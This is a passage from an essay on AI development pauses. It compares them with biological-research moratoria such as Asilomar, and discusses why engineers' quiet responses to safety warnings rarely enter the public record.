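| What they could continue | Most other genetic research | Research on mirror molecules | Depends on the limit |
| Who could enforce it | Public funders, for the work they paid for | Funders, if they agreed | No body with authority over all the companies |
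| Cost of waiting | Some months of research | A distant project | Customers, investment and possibly the lead |

In both biological cases, the people who issued the warning included some who would have done the dangerous work, so they understood it and gave something up themselves. They also named an action that a single researcher could take immediately, and had reason to expect most colleagues to take it too. An AI engineer who hears only that development should stop has no such specific action to take and no similar reason to expect colleagues to join. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg argued that scientists should agree on such rules early, while most of them still work for public institutions, because once companies dominated the research it would be too late. On that view, the best time for an Asilomar for AI has passed, though companies that already sign joint letters could still agree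 on specific limits and let outsiders check them.

### Responses that leave no record

These cases give a distorted picture of how engineers respond to warnings. Suppose 1,000 engineers hear that their next model could be dangerous. Two resign in public, 50 quietly run extra tests, 300 stop reading about the subject, and the rest carry on as before. A journalist will probably write about the two who resigned. Engineers who mute a safety channel or persuade a manager to delay a release by another week don't announce it. Both denial and ordinary protective action may be far more common than the public record suggests.

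Companies also choose which of their decisions to publicise. OpenAI wrote most of the first-hand account of its pauses, and no company has reason to announce that its staff asked for a pause and its managers refused. People who resign usually explain why afterwards, when they may remember their reasons as clearer than they were.

Laboratories have better evidence in their own records. Without identifying anyone, they could compare how many engineers ran optional tests, opened risk reports or moved to safety teams in the months before and after a warning.
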